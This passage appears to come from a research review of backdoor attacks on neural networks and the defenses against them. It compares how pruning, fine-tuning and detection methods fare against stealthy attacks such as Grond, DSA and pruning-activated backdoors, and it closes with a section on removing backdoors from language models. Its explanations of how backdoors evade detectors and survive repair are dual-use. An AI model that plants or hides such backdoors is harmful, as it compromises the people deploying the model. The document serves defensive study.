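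They tested nine combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for a ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Three detectors based on trigger inversion had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. This loss is a problem for the guarantee, because if the noise alone changes no predictions, the secret component must have caused the loss, and a defender who knows the original network's accuracy could notice it with an ordinary test set.

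The guarantee also covers only detection, not removal. A defender can prune or retrain every downloaded network without first deciding which ones have a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues recommend research on such methods, and they found that fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate in some configurations but not reliably. Their proof gives no reason to expect the backdoor to survive pruning, since the attack changes few neurons and the noise hides them only from someone who tries to identify them.

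### Triggered inputs where clean data are rare

An attack that only poisons data has produced the most striking claim of resistance to pruning. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, train a generator that adds a different faint pattern to each picture, changing no pixel by more than 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The generator aims for regions of input space where clean pictures are rare. Let $r(x)$ be the density of clean inputs at $x$ divided by the density of triggered ones, $\rho$ the poisoning rate, and $\mu(x)$ the probability that a clean classifier gives the target class. An ideal classifier trained on the poisoned data then gives the target class the probability

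$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,r(x)\,\mu(x)+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,r(x)+\rho}$$

Suppose 1% of the data is poisoned and $\mu(x)$ is zero. The target class then gets a probability of 1% where clean and triggered inputs are equally dense, and 91% where clean inputs are a thousand times rarer than triggered ones. Clean accuracy drops little, because few clean inputs fall in the regions where they are that rare. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on clean data cannot correct the model in these regions, because the data provide little information about them.

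In their test of Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed near 100% until the defender had removed almost all of the 512 filters, at which point clean accuracy collapsed too. They take this as a sign that the whole network carries the backdoor. But Fine-Pruning removes the filters that are least active on clean inputs first, so a backdoor that depended on only the five most active filters would produce the same curve. Removing the filters in a different order would distinguish the two cases.

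RNP selected "zero or near-zero" neurons for pruning at every threshold, while it neutralized the other attacks by a threshold of 0.3. The abstract reports this as zero neurons and complete immunity. If a defense removes nothing, an unchanged attack success rate only shows that its selection rule failed. The plots are also hard to match with the rest of the paper, because the reported clean accuracy is 95% in the RNP test but only about 91% for the undefended CIFAR-10 networks.

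None of the attack's objectives concern neurons, and one experiment suggests that the trigger's design accounts for much of the attack's survival. Wang and colleagues replaced the clean classifier that guides the generator with weaker ones, from 1.2 million weights down to 262,000. ASR without a defense stayed above 99%. Between the largest classifier and the smallest, ASR fell from 87.12% to 43.92% after Feature Shift Tuning, a fine-tuning defense, and from 78.68% to 12.87% after another fine-tuning defense that retrains only part of the network.

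The generator's loss also includes a small term that rewards patterns that push the clean classifier toward the target class. Some triggered pictures might therefore fool a network that has no backdoor, and pruning backdoor neurons would not stop them. The ASR of the same triggers on a clean network would show how large the share of such pictures is.

### Backdoors that pruning switches on

Pruning can also activate a backdoor. Yang and colleagues describe pruning-conditioned backdoors, in which the delivered network classifies triggered pictures correctly until someone prunes it, and then sends them to the target class. Users often prune networks to make them smaller and faster, so the attacker builds the backdoor into the part that remains after pruning. In the experiments, the backdoor activates when the user removes between 30% and 90% of the network, and Yang and colleagues measure it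 with 50% removed.

For example, the trigger might make one neuron add 10 points to the target class's score and another subtract 10, leaving the score unchanged. If the attacker gives the second neuron the properties that a standard pruning rule looks for, the user removes it and the 10 points remain. Such a backdoor can be concentrated in very few neurons. The usual comparison of ASR before and after pruning also doesn't work, because ASR starts low and rises. Yang and colleagues classify Fine-Pruning and RNP as ineffective against this kind of attack, and propose a defense that instead widens the gap between the suspected target class's score and the others on clean images.

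### Measuring how widely a backdoor is spread

Few studies measure spreading directly. Liu, Lee and colleagues counted neurons that could each lead to a working trigger, and Cheng and colleagues counted neurons whose activation rose past a threshold. Neither count includes the many small contributions of a spread backdoor. Xu and colleagues' TAC-ordered pruning comes closer because it uses the true trigger and records the effect on both accuracy and ASR. But they applied it to only one late layer, and they ranked channels by how much the trigger changes their activation rather than by how much they contribute to the target class. Wang and colleagues inferred spreading from Fine-Pruning curves alone.

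A better measurement would start with each channel's contribution $c_k$. One runs a triggered picture through the network, resets channel $k$ to the value it has for the same picture without the trigger, and records how far the target class's lead over the other classes falls. If the contributions are positive, the effective number of channels is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k c_k\big)^2}{\sum_k c_k^2}$$

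$N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 when a single channel produces the whole response and 512 when 512 channels contribute equally. If five channels contribute 2 points each and another 500 contribute 0.02 each, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 20, although half the response comes from the 500.

Channels can depend on one another, so their individual contributions may not add up to their joint effect. Researchers should also remove channels together, starting with the largest contributor, and record how many removals it takes to bring ASR below a threshold such as 50%, along with the clean accuracy at that point. Doing this in every layer would reveal a backdoor that is spread out in one layer but passes through a few channels in another. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels would show how much damage comes from pruning in general.

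Xu and colleagues already have suitable networks for this test, BadNets and Blend with and without ABI. If ABI raises both the number of channels that must be pruned to remove the backdoor and the ASR after ANP, spreading becomes a much more likely explanation. If the ASR after ANP rises but the number of channels stays the same, ABI protects the backdoor in some other way, perhaps by removing the large weights that make its channels easy to find.

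## Defenses that still catch these attacks

Attackers who hide a backdoor usually try to evade one kind of measurement, such as activity on clean inputs or outlying weights. A defender can respond by ranking neurons on a different property, or by changing the whole network without ranking neurons. Xu and colleagues ran defenses of both kinds against Grond and twelve other attacks. Three of these matter most here because their designers tried to hide the backdoor inside the network. DFST trains away the simple features of its trigger, adaptive blend (by Qi and colleagues) poisons the data with partial triggers, and Grond overwrites channels that have outlying weights.

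### Rankings that do not look for idle neurons

In Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), the defender gives every neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and trains only the masks. Leaving out the biases, the objective is

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w\big)\Big]$$

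where $w$ holds the weights of all neurons, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on clean pictures and $\delta$ is noise of at most $\varepsilon$ per neuron. The left-hand term keeps the masked network accurate. The other term keeps it accurate under the most harmful noise, which in a backdoored network tends to push clean pictures toward the target class. Training therefore lowers the masks of the neurons that make this push possible, and the defender prunes the neurons with the lowest masks.

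Spreading a backdoor across many neurons makes the masks less informative. Suppose a single backdoor neuron has an activation of 0.5 on clean pictures and a weight of 8 to the target class. Noise that strengthens the neuron by 40% adds $0.2 \times 8 = 1.6$ to the target's score, and lowering one mask removes the whole effect. If a hundred neurons each have a weight of 0.08 instead, the same noise on all of them still adds 1.6, but lowering one mask removes only 0.016. Training is then unlikely to lower any one mask, especially if the normal task also uses that neuron.

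In Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), the defender makes the network unlearn clean images and then recover its accuracy on them, and prunes the neurons that the recovery silences. These should be the backdoor neurons, because the normal task does not need them. A neuron that serves both the normal task and the backdoor should escape pruning, since the recovery needs it.

Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) removes channels whose weights could make them react unusually strongly to changes in the input. It needs no data, while ANP and RNP each had 1% of the training set in these tests, or 500 images for CIFAR-10.

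### Fine-tuning with a harder objective

Ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor because the loss on clean images is already close to zero. Four later methods change the training objective so that the weights have to move.

FT-SAM, by Zhu and colleagues, applies sharpness-aware minimization to fine-tuning. At each step, the defender shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss on clean data, then updates the original weights using the gradient at that point. The loss is higher there, so the update is larger. These larger updates are meant to shrink the large weights that backdoor neurons tend to have.

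I-BAU, or adversarial unlearning, perturbs the pictures instead of the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The defender searches for one change $\delta$ that misleads the network on many pictures, then trains the network to classify the changed pictures correctly. If $\delta$ is close to the trigger, this training removes the network's response to the trigger.

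In feature shift tuning (FST), the defender adds the inner product of the output layer's new and old weights to the loss, so training turns the new weights away from the old ones. The earlier layers then have to produce features that fit the new output layer, which should break the link between the trigger and the target class.

BTI-DBF starts from the normal task and treats whatever the task does not need as suspicious. Xu and colleagues describe its separation step with a mask $m$ over the features $g(x)$ that enter the output layer $f_L$:

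$$\min_m \sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),\,y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big) + \lambda|m|\Big]$$

The mask keeps the features that are enough to classify clean pictures correctly and leaves out those that classify them badly. The defender then trains a generator to alter pictures so that the unneeded features change a lot and the needed ones change little. The generator's output stands in for the trigger, and the defender fine-tunes the network to give the altered pictures their correct labels. The method needs more clean data than the other three, 5% of the training set compared with 1%. The reconstructed trigger is also not guaranteed to be the real one.

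### What the defenses leave of DFST, adaptive blend and Grond

The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent, for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The percentage after Grond is the share of training data the attacker poisoned.

| Defense | DFST | Adaptive blend | Grond, 5% | Grond, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.23 / 100 | 92.74 / 99.67 | 93.43 / 98.04 | 94.36 / 92.91 |
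| Fine-Pruning | 94.79 / 93.84 | 92.06 / 95.50 | 93.09 / 99.73 | 93.32 / 90.96 |
| ANP | 94.64 / 3.72 | 86.48 / 67.73 | 91.43 / 94.01 | 93.87 / 84.04 |
| CLP | 92.43 / 3.53 | 92.49 / 99.62 | 93.29 / 87.89 | 94.52 / 86.82 |
| RNP | 93.29 / 12.68 | 78.63 / 1.56 | 91.83 / 85.22 | 91.99 / 84.63 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.01 / 2.07 | 92.42 / 98.73 | 91.75 / 94.28 | 91.42 / 82.96 |
| FT-SAM | 94.70 / 0.00 | 91.23 / 22.40 | 92.02 / 80.07 | 92.34 / 76.92 |
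| I-BAU | 89.75 / 19.11 | 85.38 / 37.31 | 90.39 / 93.92 | 89.83 / 79.68 |
| FST | 93.06 / 2.66 | 90.91 / 1.19 | 93.27 / 99.92 | 93.44 / 92.71 |
| BTI-DBF | 90.41 / 22.34 | 89.17 / 7.09 | 91.88 / 99.00 | 90.39 / 91.83 |

Xu and colleagues count an attack as surviving a defense if its attack success rate stays above 60%. By that rule, DFST survives one defense, adaptive blend four, and Grond all nine. Any cutoff between 38% and 67% would give the same counts for these attacks. However, the rule ignores partial repairs. After FT-SAM, one in five triggered pictures is no longer classified as Grond's target class, but the attack still counts as surviving.

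FT-SAM eliminated the DFST backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point, and ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well. Cheng and colleagues designed DFST to evade scanners that try to reconstruct a trigger, and their training has no step that protects the backdoor from changes to the weights. Fine-Pruning, however, left an ASR of 93.84%, even though it includes a fine-tuning stage and had five times as much clean data as ordinary fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues don't explain this result, but the two defenses may have used different learning rates or training lengths.

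Against the adaptive blend attack, FST worked best, reducing the ASR to 1.19% while lowering clean accuracy by less than two points. RNP reduced the ASR to 1.56% but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, which would make the repaired network hard to use. ANP lowered clean accuracy by six points and left most of the backdoor in place. A defender without the trigger can't measure the ASR, and so can't confirm that FST is the better choice.

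No defense worked well against Grond on ResNet-18. FT-SAM did best at all three poisoning rates, leaving an attack success rate (ASR) of 79.17% at 1% poisoning. FST and BTI-DBF slightly raised the ASR at 5% poisoning, and neither changed it by more than five percentage points at the two lower rates.

The mask in BTI-DBF helps explain where that defense fails. Xu and colleagues used it to separate needed from unneeded features in each backdoored network and compared the losses of the two groups. For WaNet, IAD and Bpp, the unneeded features had a far higher loss than the needed ones, and BTI-DBF reduced the ASR of all three attacks to below 5%. The difference was smaller for AdvDoor, Narcissus, adaptive blend and Grond, and all of these except adaptive blend kept an ASR of at least 98% after BTI-DBF.

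### Where Grond does worse

On GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset, FT-SAM lowered Grond's attack success rate from 95.36% to 71.84% and clean accuracy from 95.83% to 93.80%. I-BAU and CLP left the attack success rate above 93%, and CLP lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points.

FT-SAM was probably weaker in the test on 200 ImageNet classes than on CIFAR-10. It left Grond with an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.05% and clean accuracy of 79.05%, but Xu and colleagues had shortened its training to 25 epochs because the default settings had cut clean accuracy to 46.5%. They argue that the shorter training does no harm, since FT-SAM usually converges within 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, though, three ordinary attacks (AdvDoor, Narcissus and SSDT) also kept an ASR of at least 76%, while the full version had held all twelve below 25% on CIFAR-10.

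The network's architecture affects the results more than the dataset does. Xu and colleagues tested three fine-tuning defenses on the four other convolutional networks they had attacked, using both the trigger from a ResNet-18 and the one from the victim's own architecture. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate (ASR), both in percent and measured after the defense.

| Victim | Trigger made on | FT-SAM | I-BAU | FST |
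|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ResNet-18 | 92.72 / 78.42 | 90.10 / 14.53 | 89.12 / 92.68 |
| VGG16 | VGG16 | 92.22 / 95.14 | 90.20 / 76.51 | 91.72 / 90.58 |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet-18 | 90.98 / 23.88 | 86.73 / 48.14 | 90.77 / 88.94 |
| DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 | 91.10 / 16.91 | 90.90 / 54.76 | 91.13 / 71.29 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-18 | 84.05 / 71.07 | 87.64 / 95.41 | 82.07 / 97.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B0 | 83.77 / 71.17 | 86.93 / 92.13 | 82.45 / 68.72 |
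| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | ResNet-18 | 85.07 / 2.17 | 85.25 / 91.67 | 82.78 / 3.82 |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | InceptionNeXt-Tiny | 85.64 / 90.14 | 85.49 / 97.21 | 83.92 / 97.29 |

Seven of the 24 results fall below 60%. On DenseNet121, FT-SAM removed most of the backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by only about 1.4 points. On InceptionNeXt-Tiny, FT-SAM and FST nearly eliminated the backdoor when the trigger came from a ResNet-18 surrogate but barely weakened it when the surrogate matched the victim's network. A matching surrogate had offered little advantage without a defense, so it helps mainly when the victim tries to repair the network. Xu and colleagues suspect that InceptionNeXt's large filters make the ResNet-18 trigger transfer poorly.

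Grond is also weaker when it sends different classes to different targets. At a 5% poisoning rate, this version's attack success rate was 90.43% without a defense and 90.34% after pruning with CLP, but 5.48% after fine-tuning with FT-SAM.

These defenses work less well on large networks. Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuning, FT-SAM and FST on a ResNet101 and on transformers with up to about 300 million weights, and none lowered the ASR by more than five points on any network. They suggest that a stealthy backdoor is easier to plant in a larger model. Alternatively, the trigger, whose limit they had doubled for the transformers, may fool these networks even without a backdoor, in which case removing the backdoor would not stop it.

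### Detecting the model, the input or the poisoned data

Xu and colleagues trained 20 Grond networks at each of three poisoning rates and ran five backdoor detectors based on trigger inversion. Of the 60 networks, BTI-DBF flagged 11, Neural Cleanse 8, and Tabor, a related method, 7. FeatureRE, the scanner by Wang, Mei and colleagues that searches for a group of neurons, flagged none. Unicorn, which searches for triggers in several kinds of input transformation, also flagged none. Xu and colleagues write that Unicorn tends to report every class as a target even in clean networks, so its zero may reflect how they counted such reports. They don't report false alarms for the other detectors, so some of the 26 correct flags could be chance.

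Other detectors examine each input while the network is in use. Scale-up multiplies a picture's pixel values and checks whether the predicted class stays the same, since predictions caused by a trigger tend to be unusually stable. IBD-PSC runs the same check but scales the network's weights instead. It caught every picture with a BadNets trigger and flagged 7.9% of clean ones. Against Grond at 5% poisoning, IBD-PSC caught none of the triggered pictures and flagged 10.3% of clean ones, while Scale-up caught 24.4% and flagged 17.7%.

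At lower poisoning rates, IBD-PSC's scores separate Grond's triggered pictures from clean ones, but in the wrong direction. Xu and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Against Grond, the AUC was 0.06 at 1% poisoning and 0.11 at 0.5%, so IBD-PSC almost always rated the triggered picture as less suspicious. A detector that also flagged unusually stable or unstable predictions might catch these pictures. At 5% poisoning the AUC was 0.57, so the scores were of little use in either direction.

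Confusion Training (CT) looks for poisoned pictures in the training data. The defender mixes in batches of clean pictures with random labels, so the network cannot learn the normal link between a picture's content and its label. It can still learn the link between the trigger and the target class, so any picture that it classifies according to its label is probably poisoned. CT needs the full training set, which the recipient of a finished network doesn't have.

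At 5% poisoning, CT found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the clean ones. At 2.5%, it found only 115 of 1,250 and flagged 14.8% of the clean pictures, which is worse than picking at random. At 1%, it found 208 of 500. CT found every poisoned BadNets picture at every rate. According to Xu and colleagues, CT misses Grond's pictures because the trigger consists of features of the target class, so the random labels disrupt the network's response to the trigger along with its normal knowledge. They also shortened one stage of CT to save time, which may have weakened it.

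### Defenses aimed at Grond

Besides pruning by trigger-activated change, Xu and colleagues tried another defense designed to counter Grond. It adds noise to the weights and biases of the batch normalization layers, which they hoped would disturb a backdoor that depends on carefully leveled weights.

| Noise limit | Clean network, accuracy | Grond, clean accuracy | Grond, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.76% | 94.16% | 98.04% |
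| 0.1 | 94.54% | 93.88% | 97.99% |
| 0.2 | 93.82% | 93.18% | 96.22% |
| 0.3 | 91.21% | 90.05% | 99.08% |
| 0.4 | 85.65% | 88.33% | 99.42% |
| 0.5 | 82.43% | 84.30% | 99.74% |

The noise damaged the normal task and left the backdoor intact. This is a weak test of adaptive defense because noise within a fixed range does not search for the backdoor. A defender who knows how the attacker leveled the weights could look for traces of the leveling, such as channel bounds that are too even. Xu and colleagues do not report such a test.

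Adversarial training is harder for Grond to survive because Grond's trigger is itself an adversarial pattern. The defender trains the network on correctly labeled images altered to mislead it. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a PGD attack from 3.82% to 62.24%, but Grond's ASR fell only from 98.04% to 89.69%, and clean accuracy dropped by about five points. On a DenseNet121, ASR fell from 81.07% to 64.30%.

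PGD misled the network on only 38% of the pictures, while Grond's trigger sent about 90% to the target class. If PGD had the usual limit of 8 per pixel value, the trigger was among the changes it could have found, so its search, which starts near each clean picture, must have missed the trigger in many cases. A backdoor would explain that better than general weakness to small perturbations. I-BAU relies on a similar search, which may be why it left Grond's ASR at 93.92% on the ResNet-18.

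### Why moving every weight may reach a spread backdoor

Suppose the trigger must add 10 points to the target class's score, and 400 channels add 0.05 points each, for a total of 20. If a defender prunes 40 channels, 18 points remain and the backdoor still works. Getting below 10 would require pruning more than half of the channels, which would ruin the network's performance on its normal task. If fine-tuning instead lowers each channel's contribution by 60%, a change of only 0.03 points per channel, the total falls to 8 and the backdoor fails.

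Xu and colleagues compared the weights of 512 neurons before and after each defense and found that CLP changes only a few neurons, whereas fine-tuning can update all of them. They think this is why fine-tuning defenses did better overall. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) write that fine-tuning defenses dominate recent work largely because they perform better, and that pruning methods often fail to identify the parameters responsible for a backdoor. They still defend pruning as easier to interpret and more robust when the defender has little clean data.

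Fine-tuning weakens the trigger response only if its objective changes the weights that produce that response. Training on clean images alone may not change them. FT-SAM targets large weights, but Grond's training removes the outliers that FT-SAM would shrink. Xu and colleagues found that FT-SAM changed the weights of a Grond network less than those of a BadNets network. I-BAU and BTI-DBF change the relevant weights only if they find something close to the trigger.

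The averages agree with this. The table compares the mean ASR over the four pruning defenses with the mean over the five fine-tuning defenses.

| Attack | Mean ASR after pruning | Mean ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DFST | 28.44% | 9.24% |
| Adaptive blend | 66.10% | 33.34% |
| Narcissus | 84.53% | 64.19% |
| DFBA | 5.01% | 54.59% |
| Grond, 5% poisoned | 91.71% | 93.44% |
| Grond, 0.5% poisoned | 86.61% | 84.82% |

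Fine-tuning had a lower mean ASR than pruning against seven of the twelve attacks other than Grond. Its advantage is clear against DFST, adaptive blend and Narcissus, but it has almost no advantage against Grond, the attack most likely to have a backdoor spread across many neurons. Pruning works better against DFBA, whose backdoor runs through one neuron per layer. I-BAU and BTI-DBF left DFBA's ASR at 100%, so a defender who doesn't prune would miss a backdoor that pruning removes easily.

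### Two defenses from 2026

In *CL-Guard*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues classify neurons by how much they contribute to correct answers. The defender measures this on clean images by passing relevance scores backward through the network, then grades the neurons for each image, each class and the whole model. The defender starts with the important neurons, about 30% of the network, tries random selections of moderately important ones to bring the set to 60%, and keeps the combination that best preserves accuracy.

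The defender then trains the network on clean pictures with the outputs of all other neurons blocked. In the last stage, two versions of the network share their earlier layers but have separate output layers. One version uses only the important weights and the other uses all of them. Each learns from the other's outputs, and the defender gradually lets more weights back in. Xiao and colleagues argue that this restores accuracy without reactivating the backdoor.

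The defender had 10% of the training data. Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 2.58% after CL-Guard and 8.04% after FT-SAM, with clean accuracies of 92.48% and 92.75%, respectively. On Tiny ImageNet, mean ASR was 2.11% after CL-Guard and 33.45% after FT-SAM, so FT-SAM again looks weaker on a dataset with 200 classes.

The eleven attacks do not include Grond, DFST or adaptive blend. Xiao and colleagues state that CL-Guard resists adaptive attacks, but their results tables contain no attack designed against it. Their method assumes that backdoor neurons contribute little on clean inputs and so rarely enter the important set. The pruning-aware attack of Liu and colleagues deliberately breaks this assumption by putting the backdoor into neurons that the normal task needs. A backdoor that uses most of a layer would also have many of its neurons in any set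 that covers 60% of the network. Retraining might still weaken those neurons' response to the trigger, but this would have to be tested.

Their results also show how much the measured effectiveness of a pruning defense can vary between teams. The table gives the ASR after ANP and after FT-SAM for five attacks that both teams ran on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ANP, Xu and colleagues | ANP, Xiao and colleagues | FT-SAM, Xu and colleagues | FT-SAM, Xiao and colleagues |
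|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.06% | 86.20% | 2.84% | 1.74% |
| Blend | 0.33% | 95.78% | 1.73% | 18.17% |
| WaNet | 0.49% | 68.95% | 1.03% | 0.23% |
| Bpp | 2.97% | 75.66% | 1.00% | 0.26% |
| LC | 24.43% | 19.03% | 1.91% | 42.72% |

ANP worked against four of these attacks for one team but failed against the same four for Xiao and colleagues, even though they gave it ten times as much clean data. In their BadNets test, it also cut clean accuracy to 58%. Xiao and colleagues used a slightly different ResNet-18, poisoned 10% of the data instead of 5%, and ran ANP with a benchmark's default settings. FT-SAM's results differed less between the two teams, except on LC, where the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. Grond also keeps correct labels, so another team might measure a different ASR for it after FT-SAM. All the Grond figures above come from the researchers who designed the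 attack.

The other 2026 defense, Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR) by Yang and colleagues, works on the scores the network gives each class. To find the target class, the defender trains a copy of the network to misclassify clean pictures until its accuracy is near chance, then checks which class it still favors. Yang and colleagues report that this identified the target class in all their tests.

Next, the defender trains the network on clean pictures of the other classes with the penalty

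$$\max\Big(0,\ z_c - \max_{j\neq c} z_j + m_1\Big)$$

where $z_c$ is the score of the suspected class $c$ and $m_1 = 3$. If a picture of a cat scores 6 for "cat" and 5 for the suspected class "airplane", the penalty is $5 - 6 + 3 = 2$, and it disappears once the airplane score is at most 3. A trigger that adds 2 points to "airplane" would have changed the answer before the training but not afterwards. The defender then compares the output layer's weights for the suspected class before and after this training, prunes the input channels whose weights changed most, and briefly fine-tunes the network to restore its accuracy on that class.

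On DFST, LMR used about 100 clean images to reduce the ASR from 100% to 0.70%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.56% to 94.57%. In the same test, I-BAU left an ASR of 24.16%, close to the 19.11% that Xu and colleagues measured. RNP left 99.86%, but Xu and colleagues measured 12.68%, so the two teams' results for a pruning defense differ here as well.

LMR's margin does not depend on how many hidden neurons respond to the trigger, because they all have to act through the target class's score. That makes LMR a promising candidate against a backdoor spread across many neurons. But a margin of 3 points would not stop a trigger that adds 20, and the pruning step works best when a limited number of channels feed the response. The final fine-tuning might also help Grond, because it has to teach the network the target class again and Grond's trigger imitates features of that class. Yang and colleagues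 did not include Grond among the twelve attacks they tested.

### Pruning a backdoor from a language model

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies similar pruning to language models whose backdoor makes them comply with harmful requests. Its defense, DeCNIP, first searches for short token strings that make the model respond to a harmful request as it would to a harmless one. These strings stand in for the trigger. DeCNIP then compares average activations with and without the strings in the gated MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. It selects neurons whose activation rises past two thresholds or changes sign by a large enough amount. It multiplies the weights of these neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small factor instead of deleting them. Across five models and four attacks, mean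 ASR with the original triggers fell from 65.18% to 2.52%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks. The four attacks plant their backdoors by fine-tuning or by editing weights, and none tries to spread the response over many neurons. DeCNIP would find no neurons to select if an attacker kept each neuron's change below the thresholds, and the experiments provide little evidence about such attacks.
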